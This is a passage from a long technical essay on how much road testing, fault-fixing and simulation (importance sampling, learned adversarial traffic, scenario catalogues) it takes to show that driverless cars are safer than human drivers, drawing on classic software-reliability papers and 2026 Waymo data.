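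The company has to choose the allowed number of deaths in advance. Suppose it instead plans to drive 275 million miles without a death, extends the test to 435 million after one death, and to 578 million after a second. Each row of the table is correct by itself, but cars that only just match human drivers now have three chances to pass, which raises their overall chance of passing from 5% to about 9%.

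### One failure in a billion hours

The aviation limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the zero-failure formula, showing that a system meets this limit takes three billion failure-free hours. That is about 340,000 years of continuous operation on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand machines.

Two papers published in 1993 argued that testing alone could not establish such rates. One was *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli. Their target was ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. They thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

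Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for some time without failing, they should give even odds that it will run for the same time again without failing. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion failure-free hours of observation. An observer who tests the program for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million failure-free hours must base almost all of that confidence on what they believed before the test.

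Both papers examine alternatives to such long testing, including fixing each fault as testing exposes it and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on an experimental program whose failure probability had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input over six fixes. If the trend held, the program would meet their target after 23 fixes, but finding the twenty-third fault would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini's data from a military-style command and control system also show diminishing returns. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the estimated time between failures grew by a factor of 3.7, while the total testing time grew by a factor of nearly 12.

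Another possibility is to run several separately written programs and let them vote. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, two will fail together about once in ten billion hours. But if they share a weakness and fail together once in ten million hours, Butler and Finelli point out that a tester could run them for 100 years and probably see no joint failure. Checking that the programs are independent enough takes as much testing as checking the whole system.

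Speeding up the test works for some systems. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, testing to Butler and Finelli's target takes 1.3 years. This is useful for a protection system that rarely has to act. It doesn't help with flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second, or with car software, which is similar. The tester also needs a reliable way to tell whether each answer is right.

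Butler and Finelli disliked both remaining options, which were to accept a target that testing can reach or to give up on proving reliability by experiment. Civil aviation took the second. Littlewood and Strigini write that its software guidance required good development practice because no available method could measure such low failure probabilities with enough confidence. British nuclear guidance came closer to the first option by ruling out the assumption that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A tester can check this limit with 30,000 failure-free demands.

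Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that the basic problem remained. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but it was now doubtful whether the simulator and the program that checks the results could be trusted. They also explained that they had never set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, beyond which nobody could validate software, although other writers had often attributed one to them. How much evidence a tester can collect depends on the system and the budget.

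Cars are one of the easier cases. Human driving has a rate of about three deaths per ten million hours. Butler and Finelli reserve "ultrareliability" for rates below one per ten million hours, so a car that matches human drivers would fall just short of that standard. A large enough fleet can collect the evidence for the human rate in a few years.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but if the rate varies from street to street, it still gives a bound on the average rate as long as the test covers the same mix of streets as later service. The bound will be too low if the failure rate rises after the test, for example because sensors age or traffic gets heavier, and too high if the roads get easier.

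The assumption that crashes are independent matters more, because clustering makes a crash-free record look better than it is. Suppose that crashes come in fives because each ice storm makes five taxis crash at once. An average of one crash per million miles then means one storm per five million miles. The fleet has a 55% chance of driving three million miles without a crash, rather than the 5% that the formula assumes, and it needs 15 million crash-free miles to reach 95% confidence. The effect can be large for driverless cars, which share their software and can stop together, as they did in Wuhan. Deaths cluster slightly even with human drivers, since one crash can kill several people.

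Software updates are harder to handle. If the company counts all its miles together and every update is an improvement, the bound is too pessimistic, because old versions' failures count against the new one. If an update adds a flaw, the bound is too optimistic, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. A cautious tester would restart the count after every update. A fleet that drives 36.5 million miles a year and changes its software monthly would then collect about three million miles per version, enough to show at best one failure per million miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest one reason to be less strict, though only as a first approximation. If a simple safety system without machine learning catches most of the dangerous errors and stays the same, the overall failure rate may change little when the learned part is updated.

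The test must also resemble the intended use. Easy test conditions make the bound too optimistic, and deliberately difficult ones make it too pessimistic, which is the safer mistake. Testers can't apply a standard correction because, as Littlewood and Strigini observed, engineers had no way to measure how much more stressful one environment was for software than another. A bound calculated from miles with a test driver is also too optimistic for driverless service.

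The human benchmark is also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock treated it as known so that their mileages would be as low as possible, but the US death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. If human driving has become safer, an outdated benchmark makes autonomous cars compare too favorably. With the estimated rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, the required failure-free distance rises from 275 million miles to 294 million. Unreported human crashes have the opposite effect, because they make human drivers look safer than they are.

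### Evidence that arrives after release

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper, Google had 55 self-driving cars, which had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009. A test fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, would have driven about 22 million miles a year. They said it was impossible to drive the necessary distances before releasing the cars to the public.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. It drove 50 million of those miles after the end of March. At that pace, it drives as far in about 40 days as the imagined test fleet would in a year, and it would have passed 275 million miles in early July.

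Waymo reached the distance by operating a business, so this doesn't refute Kalra and Paddock. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that the service has about 4,000 cars and provides more than 500,000 paid trips a week. The evidence came from carrying passengers among other road users after regulators had let the cars operate. Littlewood and Strigini expected this in 1993, arguing that even if engineers built an extremely reliable system, they would not know it was that reliable until it had been used a great deal.

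The mileage is also better evidence about injuries than about deaths. For injuries, it exceeds all three of the 2016 distances, the longest of which is 161 million miles. For deaths, it reaches only the first distance, which counts as proof only if nobody died, and Clubic reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. At 200 million miles a year, showing a 20% improvement in deaths would take 57 years. The aviation target of one failure in a billion hours is further off still. Even at an average of 20 miles an hour, Waymo's total is under 14 million hours, and showing that the target had been met would take more than 200 times as many.

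Collecting evidence this way puts the public at risk while the answer is unknown. If a fleet is exactly as deadly as human drivers, it will kill three people on average over the 275 million miles. A fleet ten times as deadly would reach the same average after 27.5 million, so it takes far fewer miles to detect a very dangerous fleet than to show that a fleet is safe. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies before widespread use, along with rules that regulators would revise as the results came in. But a pilot of 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would take about seven and a half years to cover 27.5 million miles. A pilot that small can fairly quickly expose a fleet hundreds of times deadlier than human drivers, but not one that is twice as deadly.

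## Why rare failures are hard to find and remove

How quickly engineers can lower a failure rate depends on how many separate causes the failures have. Suppose two companies' taxis each fail once per 100,000 miles, counting near misses as well as crashes. One company's software has 10 *hazards*, meaning kinds of situation in which it always fails, and a taxi meets each one once per million miles. The other company's software has 100,000 hazards, and a taxi meets each one once per 10 billion miles. Both companies drive 10 million miles and permanently fix each hazard the first time it causes a failure.

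A hazard that comes up λ times per mile has a probability of e^(−λ*t*) of staying hidden for *t* miles, which gives these results:

| | 10 hazards | 100,000 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate at the start | 1 per 100,000 miles | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| Hazards fixed in 10 million miles | almost certainly all 10 | about 100 |
| Failure rate afterwards | close to zero | 1 per 100,100 miles |
| Miles needed to halve the rate | 690,000 | 6.9 billion |

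The company with 100,000 hazards makes ten times as many fixes but reduces its failure rate by only 0.1%. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, driving 36.5 million miles a year, would take 190 years to halve that rate. Engineers call this kind of collection of hazards a *long tail*. Each hazard is very rare, but together they make up much of the remaining risk.

The example rescales one from Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*. His two cars each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and each is tested for a billion miles. One car faces 100 kinds of surprise and meets each kind about ten times. The other faces 100,000 kinds and meets 1% of them, so fixing those lengthens the average gap between surprises to only 1.01 million miles. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" when he applied the term to real roads. In the abstract of *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for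 AV Testing* (2018), he says only that a heavy tail could defeat a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing.

### Estimating what has not turned up yet

A company can get some idea of which situation it is in by counting repeats. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a way to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a kind nobody has seen yet. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of events.

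If a fleet has logged 200 near misses, and 30 of them are the only one of their kind, the estimated chance that the next near miss will be of a new kind is 30/200, or 15%. This estimate comes from treating each of the 200 events in turn as if it had happened last. It would have been new only if no other event shared its kind, which is true of 30 of them.

If the two companies drove 10 million miles without fixing anything, each would log about 100 failures. The company with 10 hazards would see each of them about ten times, and the estimate would be practically zero. The company with 100,000 would see almost no repeats, and the estimate would be close to 100%. So the estimate separates two fleets that have identical failure rates. (A company that fixes hazards as they appear loses the repeats, but it can watch whether its failure rate is falling.)

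The estimate depends on how finely the events are sorted. A broad category such as "pedestrian at night" will have many repeats, while one as narrow as "pedestrian in a yellow raincoat beside a parked van at dusk" will have hardly any. The estimate also doesn't account for severity, and it relies on the next event coming from the same mix of roads and weather as the earlier ones.

### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

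The best-known measurements of how failure rates vary between faults come from ordinary software. Edward Adams of IBM published a study in 1984 that traced failures in nine of the company's most widely used products. The reports came from customers between 1975 and 1980, according to Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, give the averages:

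| Average time between failures from one fault | Share of faults | Share of failures a typical user sees |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

IBM could find a fault that appears once in 5,000 years of use because many customers ran the same program. If 5,000 of them ran it all year, one would hit the fault in an average year. In every product, the rarest class contained between 31% and 34% of the faults.

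In the table, the rarest third of the faults cause less than 1% of the failures, so fixing all the other faults would have cut the program's failure rate about a hundredfold. Ladkin draws a gloomier conclusion from the same study. He argues that statistical testing can find only the faults that cause at most two-thirds of failures, because the other third are too rare, but the table suggests that he has confused faults with failures.

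For most of IBM's customers, the rare faults were therefore not worth much effort. Removing them could even do harm. Cobb and Mills report that most of the failures Adams traced came from earlier attempts to fix something else. Suppose a fix removes a fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years but has a 1% chance of adding one that causes a failure every five years. On average, the fix adds ten times as many failures as it prevents.

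Cobb and Mills use the data to argue for testing software with inputs drawn at random from expected use. They calculate that such testing improves the time between failures 21 times as effectively as tests designed to cover every path through the program, because it finds the common faults first. The advantage shrinks as those faults are removed. With only the three rarest classes of fault left, random testing would be less than twice as effective as a method that found every fault with equal ease. Ordinary driving is a form of random testing, so it should be very good at finding a car's common faults but poor at finding the rare ones that remain after those are fixed.

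### A limit on the remaining failure rate

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, found an upper limit on a program's failure rate that doesn't require knowing how common each fault is. The derivation takes two lines:

1. A fault with rate λ survives *t* hours of use with probability e^(−λ*t*), so on average it contributes λe^(−λ*t*) to the later failure rate. This is largest when λ = 1/*t*, where it equals 1/(e*t*).
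2. With *N* faults at the start, the expected failure rate after *t* hours is therefore at most *N*/(e*t*).

Here e is about 2.718. The limit exists because common faults get caught early, and rare ones that survive do little damage. The worst possible fault after *t* hours is one that shows up about once every *t* hours.

The same formula works for miles. For the taxis with 10 hazards, the limit after 10 million miles is one failure per 2.7 million miles. For the taxis with 100,000 hazards, it is one failure per 272 miles. That limit is useless because these taxis started at one failure per 100,000 miles. They would have to drive 3.7 billion miles before the limit dropped below their starting rate.

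The formula requires an estimate of *N*. For hand-written software, engineers can make a rough guess from the length of the program. Ladkin considers one defect per 4,000 lines a good result, although the best companies do better. At that rate, a 100,000-line program would have about 25 faults. After 9.2 million miles of driving and fixing faults, its expected failure rate would be at most one per million miles.

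The derivation assumes that the program's use doesn't change, that every failure leads to an immediate and correct fix, and that removing one fault doesn't affect the others. If engineers need to see *d* failures before they understand each fault, the limit becomes *d* times higher. Bishop and Bloomfield tested the theory on an experimental set of programs with 31 known faults, and most of the times to failure were within the limit. One fell far outside it because of a faulty correction. In a telephone switching system, reliability was sometimes more than ten times better than the limit required but fell after long use, apparently because new exchanges with different configurations had come into service.

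They say that the assumptions best suit simple, mass-produced software whose faults are easy to diagnose. A driverless car doesn't fit that description. They also consider the extreme case of infinitely many infinitely small faults, in which testing and fixing never change the failure rate. How much testing and fixing can improve a learned system depends on how close it comes to this extreme.

### Combinations of ordinary things

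A learned system's defects can't be counted per thousand lines of code, because most of its hazards come from differences between its training data and the world. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, argues that there are effectively infinitely many edge cases, and that many are new combinations of familiar things. For example, a self-driving car may encounter a pedestrian with a hand on a pole that has a stop sign on top. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop and then continue once the way is clear. If the pedestrian is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign around. Any reasonable training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain enough examples of both arrangements.

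Even a short list of features can produce many rare combinations. Suppose a street scene can have 100 features, such as a hand-held sign, low sun or a loose dog, each independently present in 1% of scenes. Any particular three appear together in one scene in a million, so a developer could easily have no examples of that trio. But there are 161,700 possible trios, and about 8% of scenes contain at least one. Most trios are harmless, but if the software mishandled only one in 1,000, it would have about 160 hazards, each present in one scene in a million.

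Koopman defines an edge case as anything missing or under-represented in the training data, even if it is common on the road. His team once tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it in rain or around construction work. Such a gap can be easy to fix once somebody notices it, but hazards that are rare in the world as well as in the data are harder to find and fix.

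### Why rare examples teach so little

A programmer who finds a fault in hand-written code can change the faulty line, but engineers who find one in a neural network usually add examples and train it again. Training repeatedly takes a batch of examples and calculates how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error on that batch. This adjustment is called the *gradient*. If a batch has 1,000 scenes and a dangerous situation appears in one scene per million, about 999 in 1,000 batches contain no example of it.

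Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, express this problem mathematically. They divide scenes into safety-critical and normal ones, and assume that normal scenes contribute only noise to the gradient, which averages to zero. One can then estimate the gradient from all the scenes, or set the contribution of every normal scene to zero. Both estimates are right on average, but if a share ρ of the scenes is critical, the first has at least 1/ρ times the variance of the second. When one scene in a million is critical, the first therefore needs at least a million times as many scenes for the same precision.

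The factor of 1/ρ also depends on the assumption that gradients are about as large in normal scenes as in critical ones. Liu and Feng defend this assumption mainly for the start of training, when the network's parameters are random. Later, the model handles normal scenes well and they produce only small gradients, so the assumption is probably too pessimistic. The assumption that the model learns nothing from normal scenes also seems too strong, because it learns from ordinary driving how to brake and how pedestrians move.

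The most direct remedy for rare failures is to train on the critical scenes alone, but someone has to find those scenes first. They must include near misses as well as crashes, so that the model can learn which actions avoided a crash. Even a recording of a crash may consist mostly of uneventful driving. The general approach has some experimental support. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes 2024 work by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios to the training data was more effective than adding randomly chosen ones.

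Training a model to detect rare dangers can also make it report dangers that aren't there. If a danger is present in one scene per million and the model wrongly reports it in one normal scene per thousand, there are about 1,000 false alarms for each real danger. A driverless taxi that brakes hard for every false alarm will cause crashes.

### How much data another nine takes

In many kinds of machine learning, error falls roughly as a power of the amount of training data. If error is proportional to *D*^(−α), where *D* is the amount of data, a tenfold cut in error takes 10^(1/α) times as much data. The exponents in this table are illustrative. It starts from 8,192 hours of driving and shows how long 1,000 taxis, each on the road for five hours a day, would take to collect the total needed:

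| Exponent α | Data for each further nine | Time for one nine | Time for two nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times as much | 16 days | 5 months |
| 0.5 | 100 times as much | 5 months | 45 years |
| 0.33 | about 1,000 times as much | 4.5 years | about 4,500 years |

*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) trained a system to imitate human driving directly from visual input, using training sets ranging from 16 to 8,192 hours of recordings. It evaluated the system with *open-loop* metrics, which compare the model's output with what the human driver did, without the model controlling the car.

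The data is wide-ranging, but 8,192 hours is not much driving for assessing safety. At 30 miles an hour, it is about 246,000 miles, over which human drivers at the 2013 US rate would be expected to cause 0.19 reported injuries. The average error on such recordings mostly measures ordinary driving, so it could fall steadily while the rate of serious crashes fell more slowly or not at all.

*Closed-loop* tests, in which the model's own actions determine what happens next, are closer to real driving. *What Probing Reveals* reports that Baniodeh and colleagues found a stronger alignment between open-loop and closed-loop results in 2025. That makes open-loop metrics, which are easier to run, more useful for choosing between models. But using them to predict another tenfold reduction in crashes still requires rare failures to decline with the same exponent as average error, and the long tail is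 a good reason to doubt that they do.

### Does each nine cost the same amount of work?

Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead the AI team for Tesla's driver-assistance system, describes progress in self-driving as a "march of nines" in which every nine takes the same amount of work. Whether this is right depends on how the hazards are distributed and on whether "work" means driving or fixing:

| Distribution of hazards | Driving for each further nine | Fixes for each further nine |
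|---|---|---|
| All equally common | the same | a tenth as many |
| As many in each class as in the class ten times more common | 10 times as much | the same |
| About three times as many in each class as in the class ten times more common | 100 times as much | 10 times as many |

The middle row comes from a case Bishop and Bloomfield analyse, in which the failure rate is inversely proportional to the amount of use. Karpathy's claim is true there if work means the number of fixes, but each nine still takes ten times as much driving as the last. In the bottom row, the data exponent is 0.5, and the claim is false whether work means fixes or driving.

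Measured failure data partly support the idea that each tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes the same number of fixes. In Butler and Finelli's experimental program, six fixes reduced the failure rate about a thousandfold, or tenfold for every two fixes. But on the same trend, each new fault would have taken much longer to find than the last.

Adams's data are less favourable, because the second nine takes more than twice as many fixes as the first. Fixing the five most common classes of fault requires fixing 20% of the faults and removes 93% of failures, slightly more than one nine. Fixing the next two classes requires fixing another 47% of the faults and cuts the remaining failures from 7.3% of the original number to 0.8%, slightly less than one nine.

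The command and control system studied by Littlewood and Strigini appears at first to fit the claim very well. The estimated time between failures rose by 70% between the 40th and 80th failures, and by 71% between the 90th and 130th. Each set of forty fixes produced nearly the same proportional improvement, although the later set took three times as much testing. Over the whole series, the failure rate was roughly proportional to total testing time raised to the power −0.53, so each additional nine of reliability would require about 80 times as much testing.

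But the series covers only a little over half a nine, which is too little to tell whether each fix brings a constant percentage improvement or the time between failures grows in proportion to the total number of fixes. Both patterns fit about equally well, yet the next nine would take about 160 more fixes under the first and nearly 1,200 under the second.

None of these programs was a neural network, so they are only indirect evidence about driverless cars. The assumption that each additional nine of reliability takes equal work seems to be a plausible rule of thumb for the number of fixes over a short stretch, but a bad one for the amount of driving.

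Growth can make the difference hard to see. If a company's fleet and total mileage grow tenfold every few years, and its failure rate is inversely proportional to total mileage, it gains a nine of reliability with each expansion, but its annual number of crashes stays constant. If the exponent is 0.5, the failure rate falls by a factor of only 3.2 with each tenfold expansion, and the annual number of crashes rises by the same factor.

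### Flooded roads

In 2026, Waymo cars drove onto flooded roads, and a recall followed. Anyone listing driving hazards would probably think of flooding, but it is rare per mile, so a small fleet can drive for years without encountering a serious flood.

Suppose, for illustration, that a car comes to a dangerously flooded road once every 20 million miles. Google's cars would have had about a 6% chance of coming to one in the 1.3 million miles they had driven when Kalra and Paddock wrote their report. At Waymo's 2026 pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet would come to one every five weeks on average. The encounters would come in bursts, because one storm can flood many streets.

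Koopman uses flooding as an example of a situation far outside the training data. A model trained on dry and wet roads may have no basis for deciding what to do on a flooded road. Even a flood that residents see every spring at the same underpass is an edge case for the car if the training data contain too few floods.

A reader who commented on Koopman's article suggested, without giving data, that for every Waymo car that got stuck in floodwater, several had probably driven through shallower water without trouble. If so, a company that searched its logs for cars driving through standing water could find many examples before one got stuck. Liu and Feng's argument for training on near misses supports this approach.

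Even with examples, the right behaviour is hard to specify. A camera records the surface of the water but not its depth, so a harmless puddle can look much like a dangerous flood. Engineers could program the taxis never to enter standing water, but they might then stop all over the city whenever it rained heavily.

Koopman also warns that retraining may not fix a known problem, and cites Waymo's difficulties with school buses. He speculates that *end-to-end* learning, in which one model handles everything from camera images to driving decisions, makes bad behaviour harder to correct. If he is right, the hazard-count model is too optimistic, because it assumes that every discovered hazard stays fixed.

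### Can general driving skill cover the unseen cases?

The hazard-count model may also be much too pessimistic, because it treats every hazard as a separate problem. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 600,000 miles and meets only a tiny fraction of the possible hazards, yet American drivers as a group travel roughly 100 million miles for each death. People can drive this safely because they apply what they know to situations they have never seen. Similarly, a car that learned to avoid any surface that might not support it could handle a flood, a sinkhole and wet concrete without a separate fix for each.

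The model can include this kind of learning. Suppose the 100,000 hazards fall into 100 families of 1,000, and that learning to handle one member of a family fixes the rest. A taxi meets some member of each family once every 10 million miles. After 10 million miles, the company has cut its failure rate by about 63%, compared with 0.1% if every hazard needs its own fix. After 100 million miles, it has eliminated almost all failures. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much learning to handle one hazard helps with others.

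Koopman accepts that people handle novelty well. He describes slowing down because it seemed odd that a dog in the middle of the road was standing on its hind legs. The dog was straining against a cable leash he couldn't see, held by someone at the roadside, and he would have snagged the leash if he had driven between them. He believes machine learning has no common sense and is at best uneven at imitating it. He expects companies to need remote human assistants for a long time, and thinks catching enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all.

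That is an expert's judgement, not a measurement, and it may underestimate how much models learn from ordinary driving. But people bring years of experience with water, animals and other people to their first driving lesson, and it is unclear how much of that knowledge a model can get from recordings of traffic.

Developers could remove every example of one family of hazards, such as floods, from the training data and test how often the model copes with floods anyway. Repeating this with many families would give an estimate of how well the model handles kinds of situation it has never seen. If general skill handled 99% of the 100,000 hazards, the taxis would fail once per 10 million miles instead of once per 100,000, without anyone having to find those hazards first. But each of the 1,000 remaining hazards would still turn up only once per 10 billion miles, so halving the remaining failure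 rate by driving to find hazards and fixing them would still take 6.9 billion miles.

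## Testing for rare failures without waiting for them

A company can crash simulated taxis without hurting anyone, but plain simulation, like road testing, is slow because almost every trip is uneventful. Suppose a simulated trip ends in a crash with probability one in 100 million. A count of crashes varies by roughly its square root, so estimating that probability to within about 10% takes 100 crashes, or some 10 billion random trips. If each trip takes a second to compute, a thousand computers would take about four months, and the company has to start again after the next software update.

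Faster methods make dangerous events more common in the test, then correct the results to account for this. The correction requires knowing how often each event happens on real roads, which is the weak point of most of these methods.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* has three steps:

1. Choose a distribution of situations, *q*, in which dangerous ones are much more common than under the natural distribution P.
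2. Draw *n* situations from *q*, simulate each one, and record whether the car crashes.
3. Give each crash a weight of P(*x*)/*q*(*x*), add up the weights and divide by *n*.

In symbols, the estimate is

*p* ≈ (1/*n*) Σ F(*xᵢ*) · P(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*),

where F is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. On average, a situation *x* contributes *q*(*x*) · F(*x*) · P(*x*)/*q*(*x*). The *q* cancels and leaves P(*x*) · F(*x*), so the estimate is right on average as long as *q* includes every situation in which the car can crash.

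Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in a million, and a self-driving taxi crashes in 1% of those cases and never otherwise. Its crash probability is then one in 100 million per trip. The tester adds a dangerous cut-in to half of the simulated trips and leaves the other half natural. To correct for the extra cut-ins, each crash gets a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002. In 20,000 trips there are about 10,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes, so the estimate is 100 × 0.000002 / 20,000, or one in 100 million. This is about as precise as an estimate from 10 billion random trips, which would also include about 100 crashes.

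Now suppose the taxi also crashes whenever a ladder falls off the van in front, which happens on one trip in ten million. The true crash probability is 11 in 100 million, but the tester hasn't thought of ladders, and the 20,000 trips have only about a 0.1% chance of including a falling ladder. So 999 times out of 1,000, the tester reports one in 100 million, give or take 10%, which is too low by a factor of 11. In the remaining case, a ladder falls, the crash gets a weight of 2, and the estimate rises to about one in 10,000, roughly 900 times too high. The average over many repetitions is correct, but almost every individual estimate is far too low, even though the 100 crashes it is based on make it look precise.

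Researchers call this *under-coverage*. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that it can lead to enormous weights and very unstable estimates even when the test produces plenty of failures. A common precaution is to draw some trials from the natural distribution, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does for language models. If half the trials are natural, no weight can exceed 2. But the ladder example already includes this precaution. It limits how much an unexpected failure can change the estimate, but doesn't make the tester any more likely to find one.

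The ideal *q* would produce only crashes, in the same proportions as real crashes, but calculating it requires already knowing the crash rate being estimated. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* approximates this ideal in rounds, each time shifting *q* towards the failures found in the previous round. This saves a lot of computing, but a search that finds cut-ins first could keep focusing on them and never find the ladders.

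### Teaching the traffic to be dangerous

For years, importance sampling worked mainly on short scenes with a few vehicles, because someone had to choose *q* by hand or search a small set of parameters. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose *q* in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). The surrounding vehicles drive as people do in recorded traffic, except that the network occasionally makes one of them do something dangerous, with a known probability. The network learns by trial and error, and its reward is higher when the resulting crash estimate varies less.

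Ordinary training failed because so few moments matter, a problem Liu and Feng described as the "curse of rarity". The researchers therefore deleted every moment with no risk of an imminent crash and joined the rest together. In a preliminary task, which was only to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on the remaining 0.7% learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

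The main results compare how many trips it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence:

| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m trips | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km trips | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
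| Real car, motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the test tracks, a real car drove among virtual vehicles. In the 400 m simulation, the trained traffic caused about 20,000 times as many crashes per trip as natural traffic. Weighting those crashes gave the same crash rate as natural traffic, within the precision of the test.

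The traffic that causes the most crashes doesn't necessarily give the best estimate of the crash rate. When the network generated its training data using its own latest behaviour, crashes became much more common during training, but the finished test underestimated the rate.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match the natural simulation, which is a weaker claim than matching real driving. The simulated car crashed about once per 1.6 million miles, while American drivers have a reported crash about every 530,000 miles. This difference is probably due more to the simulated motorway than to the car. The study mainly covered road geometry and moving objects, two of the six layers that engineers use to describe driving conditions, and left others, such as weather, to future work.

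### Simulators that generate the scene

Newer simulators use generative models, which can produce much more varied scenes. Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which generates camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. It builds on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general world-generating model. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, Waymo says it can explore situations its cars have never met because Genie 3 was trained on a huge variety of videos.

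Such a simulator might well produce a falling ladder that no tester had thought of. Engineers can use the resulting crash to fix the car, but they can't weight it without P, and a generator doesn't supply the number of ladders that fall per million miles. Some crashes may also be artefacts. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that steering a generator towards danger can produce physically or behaviourally implausible scenes. It also finds no standard way to measure how realistic the scenes are or how much of the long tail they cover.

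*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that drivers and safety operators resolve most conflicts before they escalate, so driving recordings rarely show a conflict ending badly. A model trained only on these recordings may therefore make the opposite error and show dangerous situations ending well too often. The paper's remedy is to train on videos of real accidents as well.

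Other work from 2026 changes how the surrounding traffic behaves. Earlier rare-event methods often relied on simplified traffic models, so *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) searches directly for dangerous vehicle movements, with a penalty for departing too far from normal traffic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses real crash records to shape simulated traffic. In its tests of five driving planners, the crash-based scenes separated good planners from bad ones more clearly than ordinary recorded driving did. That helps a company choose a planner, but it doesn't show how often the planner would crash.

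### Catalogues of scenarios

In *scenario-based testing*, engineers write a list of situations and check that the car handles each one. "A car cuts in on a motorway" is a *functional* scenario, and a machine-readable version is *abstract*. Adding ranges, such as a gap of 5 to 50 metres, makes it *logical*, and choosing exact values makes it *concrete*. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists four sources of scenarios: recorded driving, hand-written rules, machine learning, and *fuzzing*, which disrupts the system at random to see how it fails. A logical scenario with ten parameters and ten values for each has ten billion concrete versions, so testers have to pick a sample.

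Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that nobody can say when such testing should stop or how much risk remains afterwards. The car's failure probability in a random scenario is

θ = Σ θᵢ · Opᵢ,

where θᵢ is its failure probability in logical scenario *i* and Opᵢ is how often that scenario comes up in real driving. A catalogue score usually omits Opᵢ. Imagine two cars that each fail 1% of the tests in one logical scenario and pass everything else. One has trouble with motorway cut-ins, which it meets every 100 miles, and the other with wrong-way drivers, which it meets every million miles. Their scores are identical, but one fails every 10,000 miles and the other every 100 million.

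Zhao and colleagues also dispute the assumption that a catalogue finds faults faster than random driving. In one of their models, the car has a single fault in one of *n* logical scenarios, and testers divide their tests equally among all *n*. The catalogue does better only if that scenario makes up less than 1/*n* of real driving. With 10,000 tests, 100 scenarios and a fault that shows up in 1% of cases of one scenario, the catalogue has a 63% chance of finding it. Random driving has a 1% chance if the scenario makes up 0.01% of driving, and finds the fault almost certainly if it makes up 20%. The catalogue is therefore better at finding rare faults, but fixing these reduces the overall failure rate the least.

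The argument against treating a pass rate as a measure of safety is convincing, but it doesn't rule out scenario catalogues. Zhao and colleagues accept that scenario tests can estimate the remaining risk if testers know how often each scenario, and each version of it, occurs. For the car that has trouble with wrong-way drivers, 100 million miles of road records would contain about 100 encounters, and 10,000 simulated encounters would produce about 100 failures. Multiplying encounters per mile by failures per encounter gives the failure rate per mile to within about 14%, if the simulated encounters resemble real ones. Estimating it to within 10% by driving alone would take 10 billion miles.

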